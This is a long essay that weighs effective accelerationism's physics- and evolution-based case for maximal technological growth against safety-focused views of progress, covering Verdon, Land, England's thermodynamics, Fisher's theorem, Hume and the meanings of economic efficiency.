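# Effective accelerationism and safety-focused progress: what should technological progress optimise for?

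## The dispute and its terms

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its members want technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), to go as fast as possible under free competition. Safety-focused progress here means the views of people who welcome technology but would slow it, steer it or change the order in which technologies are developed, to avoid catastrophe and serve openly stated human goals. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how dangerous AI is and what markets do well, and partly about ethics, specifically what progress should increase if people can speed it up or steer it.

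### Ends, means and objectives

Philosophers divide good things into final goods, which are worth having for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which are worth having for what they lead to. A train ticket bought to visit a sister is an instrumental good, and it loses its point if she decides to come to the buyer instead. Time with her may well be a final good. Some goods are both, such as health, which people enjoy and also need for nearly everything else they do. Money, energy and computing power are easy to mistake for final goods because they help with almost any plan, but that doesn't mean they are worth having without one.

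An objective is the quantity or state of affairs that people or other forces have set a process up to increase. If a government ranks schools by exam results, exam results will tend to become the schools' objective, whatever the teachers think education is for. An observer can learn what a process increases by watching it, but not whether that thing is worth increasing. This distinction matters for most arguments about progress. Competition between firms may favour efficiency, and natural selection certainly favours replication, but anyone who treats efficiency or replication as a final good still has to explain why.

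Progress also has a rate, a direction and an order. A government that funds research can change the rate by doubling the whole budget, or the direction by moving money towards vaccines and away from methods for altering viruses. It can change the order by insisting that the vaccines are developed before those methods. So someone can consistently want faster progress overall and slower progress in one field.

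### How e/acc began

The earliest known e/acc text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, who used the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they tried to derive the case for growth from thermodynamics and evolution.

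In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then Verdon had founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup (Fortune, 2023). The movement's best-known theorist therefore had a commercial interest in faster AI, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but doesn't make them false.

Verdon describes the aim of e/acc as climbing the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank possible civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses power on the scale of a planet, a Type II on the scale of a star, and a Type III on the scale of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Under this formula, Type I means 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type needs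 ten billion times as much as the last. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of about 0.73. Type I would require some 500 times as much power, which would take a little over three centuries to reach at 2 per cent growth a year.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations only by how much power they use. A civilisation that used 10¹⁶ watts to run hospitals would rank level with one that used the same amount to run prison camps. The scale gives e/acc an objective that anybody can measure, which most moral theories lack, but e/acc still needs a separate argument that using more energy is good in itself.

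### The debt to Nick Land

Accelerationism is much older than e/acc. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market instead of out of it. The English philosopher Nick Land took up the idea at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and the critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" for this line of thought in 2010.

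Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains the core of accelerationism with feedback loops. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to a set temperature. Capitalism, for Land, runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and each round makes the next one bigger. The loop has no goal outside itself. "It grows in order to grow," Land writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also doubts that anyone could take control of the process now, because acceleration leaves less and less time to deliberate, and institutions that try to act find that they have started too late.

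If Land is right, asking what technological progress should optimise for is pointless, because the process serves no final good and nobody controls it.

Verdon and his co-author borrowed much from this. In a note to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But they think the process leads somewhere worthwhile, to a larger civilisation and the spread of consciousness beyond the solar system, though they claim no particular loyalty to biological life. They also urge people to help it along, which makes sense only if human choices affect its rate. On direction they are closer to Land. They hold that no central authority can control a system as complex as an economy, and they would leave its course to competition. But even if planners choose badly, it doesn't follow that competition produces good results, and e/acc would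 still need a standard for judging them. Despite these differences, Land has expressed support for e/acc.

### Effective altruism, investors and the White House

The name e/acc is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists concluded that AI might wipe out humanity and that developers should go carefully. E/acc's founders consider this caution itself dangerous. The two groups also disagree about charity. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos calling charitable gifts a waste because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He recommended investing in startups.

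The two camps disagree less than their insults suggest. The founders' notes target the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism, not the many effective altruists who work on global poverty. Bayeslord has complained about people who think e/acc opposes work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The New Atlantis reports that he calls such work valuable "reliability engineering". Effective altruists generally don't want to stop AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that they often push for a slower timeline but still push for development.

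Support from investors turned effective accelerationism from a Twitter joke into a movement with money behind it. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their online profiles. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 brought similar ideas to a much wider public. At that stage the movement had no clear political leaning, and its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

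That changed, at least among the investors. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, saying they would back any candidate who supported their "little tech" agenda. After Trump won, other technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. In September 2026 Basu (2026) wrote in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* of the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine". David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser for the president's first year back in office, had helped build that doctrine, which called for moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. Andreessen sat on the president's science council. Also in September, Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks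 a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

The White House and the founders of e/acc recommend much the same thing for different reasons. The White House appeals to rivalry between nations, while the founders appeal to physics and the growth of civilisation as a whole. It would therefore be a mistake to read the White House's doctrine back into e/acc, and a good argument against one may not affect the other. Some critics doubt that principle mattered much to the investors. Techdirt's hostile account, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), argues that they wanted access and power all along.

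Voters were less keen. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend without limit) struggled to turn pro-AI money into victories in the November 2026 midterm elections. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million to a network called Leading the Future. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) found that the network picked three competitive general-election races and lost all three. Bad timing probably explains some of this. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Democratic wave.

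### The safety-focused side

Critics of e/acc often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. This definition leaves open whether such a system has any experiences. Maréchal (2026), a critic of the AI industry, describes AGI and superintelligence in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* as the industry's idea of a "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" class of beings. That notion is far stronger and easier to ridicule, but the arguments about jobs and control depend only on the weaker definition.

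An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford debate the risk from AI, and Collier complains that people who compare their odds of "doom" often have different things in mind. One person may be thinking of extinction and another of a future in which AI overlords confine humans to Earth as a lush nature reserve. The second future could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have permanently lost nearly everything else it might have done.

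**Those who fear extinction** are the critics whom e/acc was founded to oppose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter to ask AI companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to ask governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than a thousand people signed at first, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a separate statement that named extinction as a risk of AI, and they continued to build the technology. Anthropic has since given $40 million to a group whose allied super PACs back candidates who favour binding rules for the leading AI companies.

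**Those who fear concentrated power** need not believe any of this. Maréchal regards forecasts of imminent AGI as hype that rests on cult-like beliefs, and she asks why a society would bet its economy and its democracy on them. Her opening example is Musk, whose fortune exceeds $900 billion. Gage describes a related faction, the "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They might accept fast progress under different owners, but that would not reassure someone who expects the systems themselves to escape control.

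**Progress advocates** start from e/acc's side of the argument. Their movement took shape after the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called in 2019 for a new science of progress. Crawford, who speaks for it in the exchange with Collier, thinks that nothing in human history has done people more good than the progress of recent centuries, and that this progress is fragile. But he also says that "there is not a single dial of progress" and that people can and should steer which technologies get made. For AI, he wants thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He does not want the state to license chips or training runs, or to create an agency to approve models.

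Crawford worries that steering is difficult in practice because it is hard to know beforehand which inventions will do harm. He thinks that people who praise steering in general, without working out what it means in a given field, soon end up asking for a halt. Collier, who sympathises with effective altruism, answers that much of the work consists of building things, such as security protocols for DNA synthesis machines and observatories that detect viruses in wastewater. That reply is strong for biology, where the examples exist. Collier sees similar work under way in AI, such as better safety tests, but concedes that much more remains to be done. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a similar programme called defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power.

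**Labour and religious critics** ask how progress affects the people who live through it. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors help fund one of the populist groups that campaigned against industry-backed candidates in 2026. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name because Leo XIII had written about workers in the industrial revolution and because AI may affect human dignity and labour. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, nonetheless treats science and technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in creation.

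E/acc supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The word fits supporters of degrowth, who want less production and consumption, but few of the people discussed above. Most of them want more technology of some kind, and many make it for a living. Collier even calls many effective altruists "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". The critics also disagree about what they would give up. Someone who fears extinction may accept years of delay to avoid it, while Crawford would see a general slowdown as a disaster in itself. E/acc supporters therefore need several replies, because a good answer to the fear of extinction would not address a teacher's worry about who will own the machines.

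### How fast AI is moving

In May 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the White House enough that officials considered a plan to spend up to 90 days reviewing the most advanced models before release. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months is a very long time at the frontier of AI and that the wait could slow American companies while China raced ahead. If they were right about the pace, a model could be out of date before an ordinary regulator had finished studying it.

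Investors have bet large sums that the pace will continue. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and had a market value of more than $2 trillion by September. Maréchal notes that a major part of its pitch depended on the claim that the industry is close to AGI or something beyond it. In NBC's November exit poll, 56 per cent of American voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

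## The argument from physics and evolution for maximum growth

The founders of e/acc could have defended growth by pointing to longer lives and fewer hungry people. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord start from physics instead and work up from molecules to markets in a loose list of points. Put in order, their argument is roughly this:

1. Matter that takes in energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which rises as energy spreads out into heat. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has done this.
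2. Life and evolution are cases of this tendency. So is intelligence, which helps living things find resources, and so is capitalism, in which companies and states compete for resources as organisms do.
3. A population adapts faster when its members vary more, and competition preserves variety.
4. Under free competition, then, civilisation will tend to grow, become more intelligent and capture more energy.
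5. People should follow this "will of the universe".
6. So people should speed up technology and leave competition free.

Points 1 to 4 are claims about how the world works, which physicists, biologists and economists can check. The first claim about what people should do comes with the appeal to the will of the universe, and that step needs its own defence even if all the science is right.

### The heat of a bacterium

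The claim about matter comes from Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He built on a relation that another physicist, Gavin Crooks, derived in 1999. Imagine a few molecules in warm water that pass through a series of arrangements while the water stays at a steady temperature. Call this path γ, and call the same path run backwards, like a film in reverse, γ*. Crooks showed that

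P(γ) / P*(γ*) = exp(Q / kT)

P(γ) is the probability of the path, and P*(γ*) is the probability of the reversed path when any outside force also runs backwards. Q is the heat that the molecules give off along the path, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The more heat a change gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. A change that gives off 10 kT, a tiny amount of heat at room temperature, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. Billiard balls never roll back into their triangle because friction has turned their energy into heat in the cloth, and the atoms of the cloth would have to push the balls in exactly the right way to return that energy.

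Crooks's relation compares a change with its own reversal, so it does not yet rank one future above another. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which appeared in a journal the following year, used the same reasoning to find the least heat that a living thing can give off when it copies itself. He took one bacterium that becomes two. In the reversal, one of the two would have to fall apart into the food that went into it. If p is the probability of this happening in the time that a division takes, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system (in units of k), the average heat Q has to satisfy

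Q / kT ≥ ln(1/p) − ΔS

The minimum heat is therefore larger when reversal is less likely. England estimated p for the gut bacterium *E. coli* from its 20-minute division time and the roughly 600-year lifetime of the chemical bonds in its proteins. He concluded that the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat, which he found remarkably efficient.

So a replicator has to release heat, and more of it if it copies itself faster or lasts longer. This requirement doesn't imply a tendency to use as much energy as possible. In England's comparison of two molecules, a strand of RNA that copies itself every hour and lasts four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can supply. The molecule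 that would have to release more heat is therefore the one that can't replicate under these conditions. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederives England's relation by a different route, gives as one consequence that a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". This is only a potential, because something can dissipate plenty of heat, as a kettle does, without replicating.

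### Does the universe favour energy use?

England went further with an idea he called dissipative adaptation. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and his co-authors argued that systems that an outside force keeps pushing should tend towards organised states that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that force and dissipating it, even if nothing in them can copy itself. A push can carry a system over a barrier that random jostling would almost never get it across. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry the system back. Changes that happen while the system absorbs a lot of energy therefore tend to last and accumulate.

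Chemists have seen something like this in a mixture of molecules that form fibres. Shaking the mixture snapped the fibres, and each break made two new ends that could grow. A type of fibre that snapped easily could then compete with one that normally grows faster.

The mathematics compares two possible outcomes, j and k, of the same starting state i:

P(i→j) / P(i→k) = exp(−(Eⱼ − Eₖ) / kT) × (Rⱼ / Rₖ) × (Aₖ / Aⱼ)

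E is the energy of an outcome. R is the probability of getting from that outcome back to the start when the outside force runs in reverse, so it reflects how easily the system can move between the two. A is the average of exp(−W/kT) over all the paths to the outcome, where W is the work the system absorbs on the way. If nearly every path to outcome j absorbs a lot of work, Aⱼ is small, and j becomes more likely.

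The word "exponentially" in the e/acc founders' notes is therefore partly justified, but Verdon and bayeslord leave out the condition that the arrangements be about equally easy to reach. If j and k have the same energy and are equally easy to reach, but the paths to j always absorb 10 kT more work, j is about 22,000 times as likely as k. If Rⱼ is instead a million times smaller than Rₖ, k is about 45 times as likely as j. England guessed that among a vast number of possible arrangements, many would be about equally easy to reach, but he treated this as a speculation for experimenters to test case by case.

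A system that has absorbed a lot of energy may lose the ability to absorb more. A wine glass that resonates strongly enough with a singer's voice breaks, and the pieces no longer ring. In a 2015 passage quoted by a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, England used this example to warn that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Dissipation will therefore not necessarily keep increasing. Systems close to equilibrium even settle into the state in which they produce the least entropy.

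The essay criticises e/acc, though its author thinks England's derivation is correct. The problem is that Verdon and bayeslord apply it to the universe as a whole. England's equation holds for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force supplies it with energy. The Earth in sunlight is such a system, but the universe isn't, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies it with energy.

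Even for a planet, the amount of energy dissipated is a poor guide to whether anything lives there. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of solar energy, and it is dead. Sunlight that falls on bare soil ends up as heat, just as it does after passing through a tree. (The commenter who quoted England thinks that a tree does dissipate more than bare ground. The essay's author replies that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil and the efficiency of the plant, and the general principle doesn't supply those.)

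Black holes are a more dramatic counterexample, because they hold most of the entropy in the observable universe. The essay describes a hypothetical Type III civilisation, one that uses the power of a whole galaxy, which steers two modest black holes apart to save an inhabited system. Preventing the merger would cancel out trillions of years of the civilisation's own entropy production. If producing entropy were the measure of success, it should have let the system's inhabitants die. I don't think anyone in e/acc would accept that, which suggests that they never cared about entropy itself.

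England has been careful about how people use his work. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016) describes him avoiding words such as "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. In 2017 the novelist Dan Brown put a fictional Jeremy England in *Origin*, whose theory threatens to make religion obsolete. England replied in a newspaper column, reproduced in a mailing-list thread called *Proofs of God?*, that physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life". He was responding to the novel, not to e/acc, but his point also applies to anyone who tries to derive a complete account of what matters from thermodynamics.

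### From entropy to persistence

Verdon now talks less about producing entropy and more about persistence. In a 2026 documentary interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, released as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he now openly presents e/acc as a framework for "describing what is good, what is moral from first principles". He argues that systems have to predict their surroundings and capture free energy to last, so persistence and energy capture are linked. He wants to maximise how long civilisation lasts and measures its progress by the energy it captures.

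This avoids the problem with black holes, but things can persist without using much energy. A bacterial spore survives for years by almost shutting down, and a diamond can last for billions of years without capturing any energy. Verdon would presumably say that he means the persistence of complex, living things in a changing world. That is reasonable, but the choice of which kind of persistence counts is then his own and doesn't follow from the equations. England made a related point in his paper on replication. Atoms aren't labelled as copies of anything, so an observer has to decide what counts as the thing that copies itself before applying physics to the copying.

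Verdon also draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things act to reduce surprise. Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's model fits what it senses, and organisms keep it low. Verdon wants civilisation to capture a different kind of free energy, the kind in fuel and sunlight. The two may be connected, and Verdon says he is working on papers with people from Friston's circle, but the shared name doesn't prove a connection.

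The step from organisms to capitalism is even weaker. Customers and investors reward companies for profit, and companies often try to cut their energy costs. Verdon's own company is an example. He says he left quantum computing to build chips that run AI on far less energy, and he admires the human brain for running on 20 watts. Cheaper computation may lead people to use so much more of it that total energy use rises anyway. Economists would have to establish that from data on prices and use, because it doesn't follow from Crooks's relation.

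### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The biological part of the argument rests on a theorem that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fitness here means the average number of offspring that an organism leaves. Fisher's theorem is that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. For separate generations, and for organisms that pass their fitness on exactly, the formula is

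change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

In a population with two groups of equal size, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.1. Each group lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, and selection should raise the mean by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. A direct count gives the same answer. The fitter group has more offspring and grows from 50 to about 54.5 per cent of the population, which brings the mean to about 1.109. If the groups had fitness 0.9 and 1.3 instead, the mean would still be 1.1, but the variance would be 0.04 and the mean would rise four times as fast.

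Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. Once the fitter group has taken over completely, everyone has fitness 1.2 and improvement stops until something new appears. Verdon and bayeslord are right to care about variety, because an economy in which every firm has to do the same thing will discover little and may be unable to adapt when conditions change. Verdon still cites Fisher in 2026, and adds that genetic variety helps protect a species against an environment nobody can predict.

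But the theorem covers less than the founders need. For decades many biologists read Fisher as claiming that average fitness always goes up, which is plainly false, since populations decline and species die out. In 1972 George Price, an American working in London, showed what Fisher had meant. The theorem covers only the part of the change that comes from selection acting on gene frequencies while the environment stays fixed. Fisher used "environment" broadly, to include crowding, rivals and even the other genes in the population. Price had already found an equation that separates the two parts:

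total change = variance / mean + average change between parents and offspring

The average counts each parent once for every offspring it leaves. Suppose the growing population in the example above gets crowded, and every member of the next generation has 0.05 lower fitness than its parents had. Selection still adds 0.009, but crowding subtracts 0.05, so mean fitness falls from 1.1 to about 1.059.

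Competition often causes this kind of deterioration, because selection can favour the winners at each step without making the group better off. Trees in a forest grow tall to escape one another's shade, but once they have all done so, none gets much more light than before, and each has had to grow a trunk. Advertising can work the same way. A company that spends heavily may take customers from its rivals until they spend as much, and then they all pay more for roughly the customers they started with.

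Companies also pass on traits far less reliably than organisms do. A firm that does well because its rival's factory burned down adds to the variance between firms, but it has no winning trait to pass on. Fisher's theorem covers only the variance that parents transmit to their offspring. Markets probably do transmit some, as when competitors copy a good product or a successful manager trains others, but how much depends on the industry.

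More variance isn't an improvement in itself, either. Suppose a harmful mutation cuts fitness from 1.1 to 0.5 in half of a uniform population. The mean drops to 0.8 and the variance rises from zero to 0.09. In the next generation the mean rises by about 0.11, more than ten times as fast as in the first example, but it only reaches 0.91, which is still below the original 1.1. Judging by the speed of adaptation alone would mean counting this harmful mutation as an improvement.

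Selection works because failures are local. A bad variant dies out while the rest of the population carries on, and a city survives when one of its restaurants closes. Hsu put to Verdon the objection that cautious people would accept as much variety as possible if they could limit the risk of the worst outcomes for humanity. Verdon replied that they can't have both, because big innovations come from the same extreme events that caution would remove.

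He is right that regulators can't sort surprises into good and bad in advance. But other fields manage, imperfectly, to allow experiments while limiting the harm they can do. A drug trial lets researchers test a new molecule on a hundred volunteers before millions take it. Whether anything similar would work for AI is an open question, and Fisher's theorem doesn't help answer it, because the theorem has no term for an experiment that wipes out the whole population.

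### From what nature favours to what is good

Even if physicists resolved all these difficulties and proved that civilisations tend to capture more and more energy, the founders would still need a reason to help them do so. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, the fact that 40,000 people cross a bridge every day doesn't by itself imply that the city ought to repair it. The conclusion also needs a premise about values, perhaps that people ought to be able to get to work safely. Such premises are often easy to accept, and Hume only asked writers to state them.

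The e/acc argument is missing a premise, something like "people ought to promote whatever the laws of physics make likely". That premise is hard to believe. The same thermodynamics makes it likely that stars will burn out and free energy will run down until nothing can live, and nobody concludes that people should hurry this along. A reader who commented under the founders' notes asked Verdon and bayeslord to imagine a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle and still have no good reason to refuse her treatment.

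Urging people to obey a law of nature is also odd. The LessWrong post notes that a person thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If progress needs supporters, it isn't inevitable, and any natural tendency towards it can't be very strong. In 2026 Verdon tells Manifold that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody has the power to stop it, but he also warns that a world government might stifle it and says the world is far easier to steer than people think.

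The most charitable reading is that someone will always push ahead, and each person can choose whether to join them. That reading is consistent, but it drops the idea that physics settles the matter. It also makes the fear of a world government harder to explain, since someone would presumably evade its control too.

G. E. Moore attacked an earlier version of the argument in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. His target was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tied ethics to evolution and often wrote as though conduct were better because it was more evolved. Moore argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", it would be pointless to ask whether something more evolved was good, just as it is pointless to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is good, and it also makes sense to ask whether it is good for a civilisation to capture more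 energy.

Moore's test isn't quite decisive. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Someone in e/acc could say that goodness likewise turned out to be energy capture, whatever people mean by the word. But chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained what people already knew about water, such as what happens when an electric current passes through it. Identifying goodness with energy capture would have to explain what people already know about goodness, and I can't see how it would explain, for example, why kindness is better than cruelty when both use the same amount of energy.

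Spencer could also appeal to pleasure, since he held that life is worth living only if it brings more pleasure than pain. Verdon rejects that standard. He thinks pleasure and pain are rough signals that evolved to track animals' chances of lasting, so it makes more sense to aim at lasting directly. But a feeling's origin doesn't settle its value, though he may well be right about why pain exists. Sex presumably evolved to be pleasant because it leads to children, but a couple who use contraception aren't wrong to value the pleasure anyway.

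Verdon also departs from his measure when he discusses actual people. He describes two ways of adapting humans to Mars. Settlers could have huge numbers of children, of whom a few would survive while the rest "suffer and die", or they could use genetic engineering, which he prefers. Yet earlier in the conversation he had said that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. Elsewhere he praises AI for saving lives, improving health and raising the quality of life, which are the ordinary human goods he says physics should replace. Saying that he prefers engineering only because it is quicker would therefore not resolve the inconsistency.

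He compares critics who find e/acc insufficiently human-centred to the people who objected when Galileo moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. But astronomers could settle the Earth's position by observation, and observation cannot show that a galaxy full of machines is better than a village. Ventura (2026), in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn’t Describe Aliens. It Describes Us*, traces the Kardashev scale to Kardashev's original paper on how radio signals might stay detectable between the stars, where transmitter power was one of the things that mattered. The scale only later became a ranking of civilisations, and then a picture of the future. Hsu explains e/acc's idea of goodness by imagining aliens who visit and marvel at how much of the Sun's output humanity has captured. That scenario suits the scale's original purpose, since the scale measures what a distant observer would notice.

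Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and prominent defender of Darwin, rejected attempts to derive ethics from evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that the feelings of thieves and murderers had too, and that evolution gave no reason to prefer one set to the other. He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest vegetation might be lichens. Huxley thought moral progress meant resisting the struggle for existence, much as a gardener keeps out weeds that would otherwise take over.

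Gardeners evolved too, as Huxley later admitted, so their weeding is as natural as the weeds. This objection is correct, but it further weakens e/acc's argument. If everything people do is part of nature, so is a law that slows down AI, and appealing to the will of the universe can't settle whether to pass it.

### Growth as a condition of survival

Verdon has a better argument, which he sums up in 2026 as "accelerate or die". It starts from things people already value, such as their children, their friends, music and knowledge, rather than from a goal attributed to the universe. All of these depend on somebody being alive to enjoy them. The world keeps changing, and civilisations that can't adapt eventually meet something they can't survive. More energy, knowledge and intelligence make it easier to adapt, so anyone who values anything has a reason to want growth. This meets Hume's demand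 because the conclusion rests on values as well as facts.

I think the argument succeeds against anyone who would stop technological progress for good. An asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, and the Sun is slowly brightening, so in about a billion years the Earth will probably be too hot for complex life. A civilisation that refused all new technology would eventually die out because it couldn't protect itself from such threats. Verdon compares an Earth that kept accelerating and can deflect an asteroid with one that stopped and can't. But most safety-focused critics don't want to stop progress for good, and the argument is much weaker against those who only want to slow or redirect some of it.

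One reason is that a short delay adds little risk. Asteroids as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so a delay of ten years adds roughly one chance in ten million that one arrives before humanity is ready. Avoiding that risk is worth something, but other risks could easily outweigh it. Asteroid defence also depends on particular technologies. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The mission depended far more on good telescopes and accurate navigation than on how much energy humanity could produce.

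Rivals are a more urgent threat than asteroids. Hsu imagines a world in which one region slows AI down and another develops it without restraint, and he and Verdon agree that the slower region would become irrelevant. They may be right, and a government that worries about being conquered has good reason to keep pace with its neighbours. But that doesn't show that maximum speed is best for all of them together. Each tree in a forest has to grow tall to compete for light, yet all of them would need much less wood if they all stayed short. Verdon thinks an agreement to limit AI wouldn't hold, because America and China would both continue in secret. That is a serious objection, but it is a prediction about what governments can verify and enforce, which thermodynamics can't settle.

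The argument also doesn't specify what has to survive. Verdon admits that a species that stays exactly as it is will eventually fail to fit its surroundings, while one that changes quickly enough to keep up may end up with little in common with what it was. He is at peace with every possible path, including one that leads to machines with no tie to humans. A parent who supports growth for the sake of her grandchildren could reject that outcome without contradicting the survival argument.

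The argument therefore establishes that growth is a very important instrumental good. People need food for nearly everything they do, but it doesn't follow that they should eat as much as possible. Growth is worth having as long as it protects the things people wanted it for, and the same argument would count against any kind of growth that put those things at risk.

Verdon comes close to accepting this. He worries that people who study terrible viruses to prevent them may create one and let it escape from the laboratory. If he is right, people would be safer learning more slowly in at least one field, and we could not identify that field from the total energy that civilisation captures.

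## Efficiency as the measure of progress

Most people who defend fast technological progress start from efficiency rather than physics. They point out that technology lets people produce more with less, and that almost anyone can find a use for what they save. But economists use "efficiency" in several senses, and a change that is efficient in one sense can leave many people worse off.

### Three meanings of efficiency

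In its simplest sense, efficiency is output divided by input. An LED lamp gives about 100 lumens of light per watt and an old filament bulb about 15, so the LED is more than six times as efficient. But the old bulb is better at producing heat, which can also be useful. When American cities fitted LEDs in their traffic lights, some found that snow covered the signals because the old bulbs' heat was no longer melting it. For a whole economy, the usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work.

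A different idea of efficiency is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains, in their own judgement, and nobody loses. A state of affairs is Pareto efficient if no such improvement is possible. Few people would object to a Pareto improvement, but hardly any large change is one, since somebody nearly always loses. Pareto efficiency is also compatible with almost any distribution of wealth. If one man owned all the food in a town and wanted to keep it all, the town could be Pareto efficient while his neighbours starved, because giving them food would make him worse off.

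In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's Corn Laws, whose repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought economists could recommend repeal on these grounds and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landlords.

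Suppose a warehouse owner installs robots and gains $100,000 a year. Three workers lose their jobs and find new ones that each pay $20,000 a year less. The owner's gain exceeds the workers' total loss of $60,000, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the owner pays them nothing. It would become a Pareto improvement if the owner split, say, $70,000 a year equally among the workers, which would leave the owner $30,000 better off and the workers $10,000 better off in total. An economist who calls the robots efficient may mean only that such a payment is possible, but the audience may think everyone gained.

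The test also counts gains and losses in money, and what people will pay depends on how much they have. Suppose planners can route flights from a new airport over either of two districts. In the richer district, 1,000 households would each pay $2,000 a year to keep the planes away, or $2 million in all. In the poorer one, 5,000 households hate noise just as much but can afford only $200 each, or $1 million in all. Judged by willingness to pay, the efficient choice is to fly over the poorer district, which disturbs five times as many homes.

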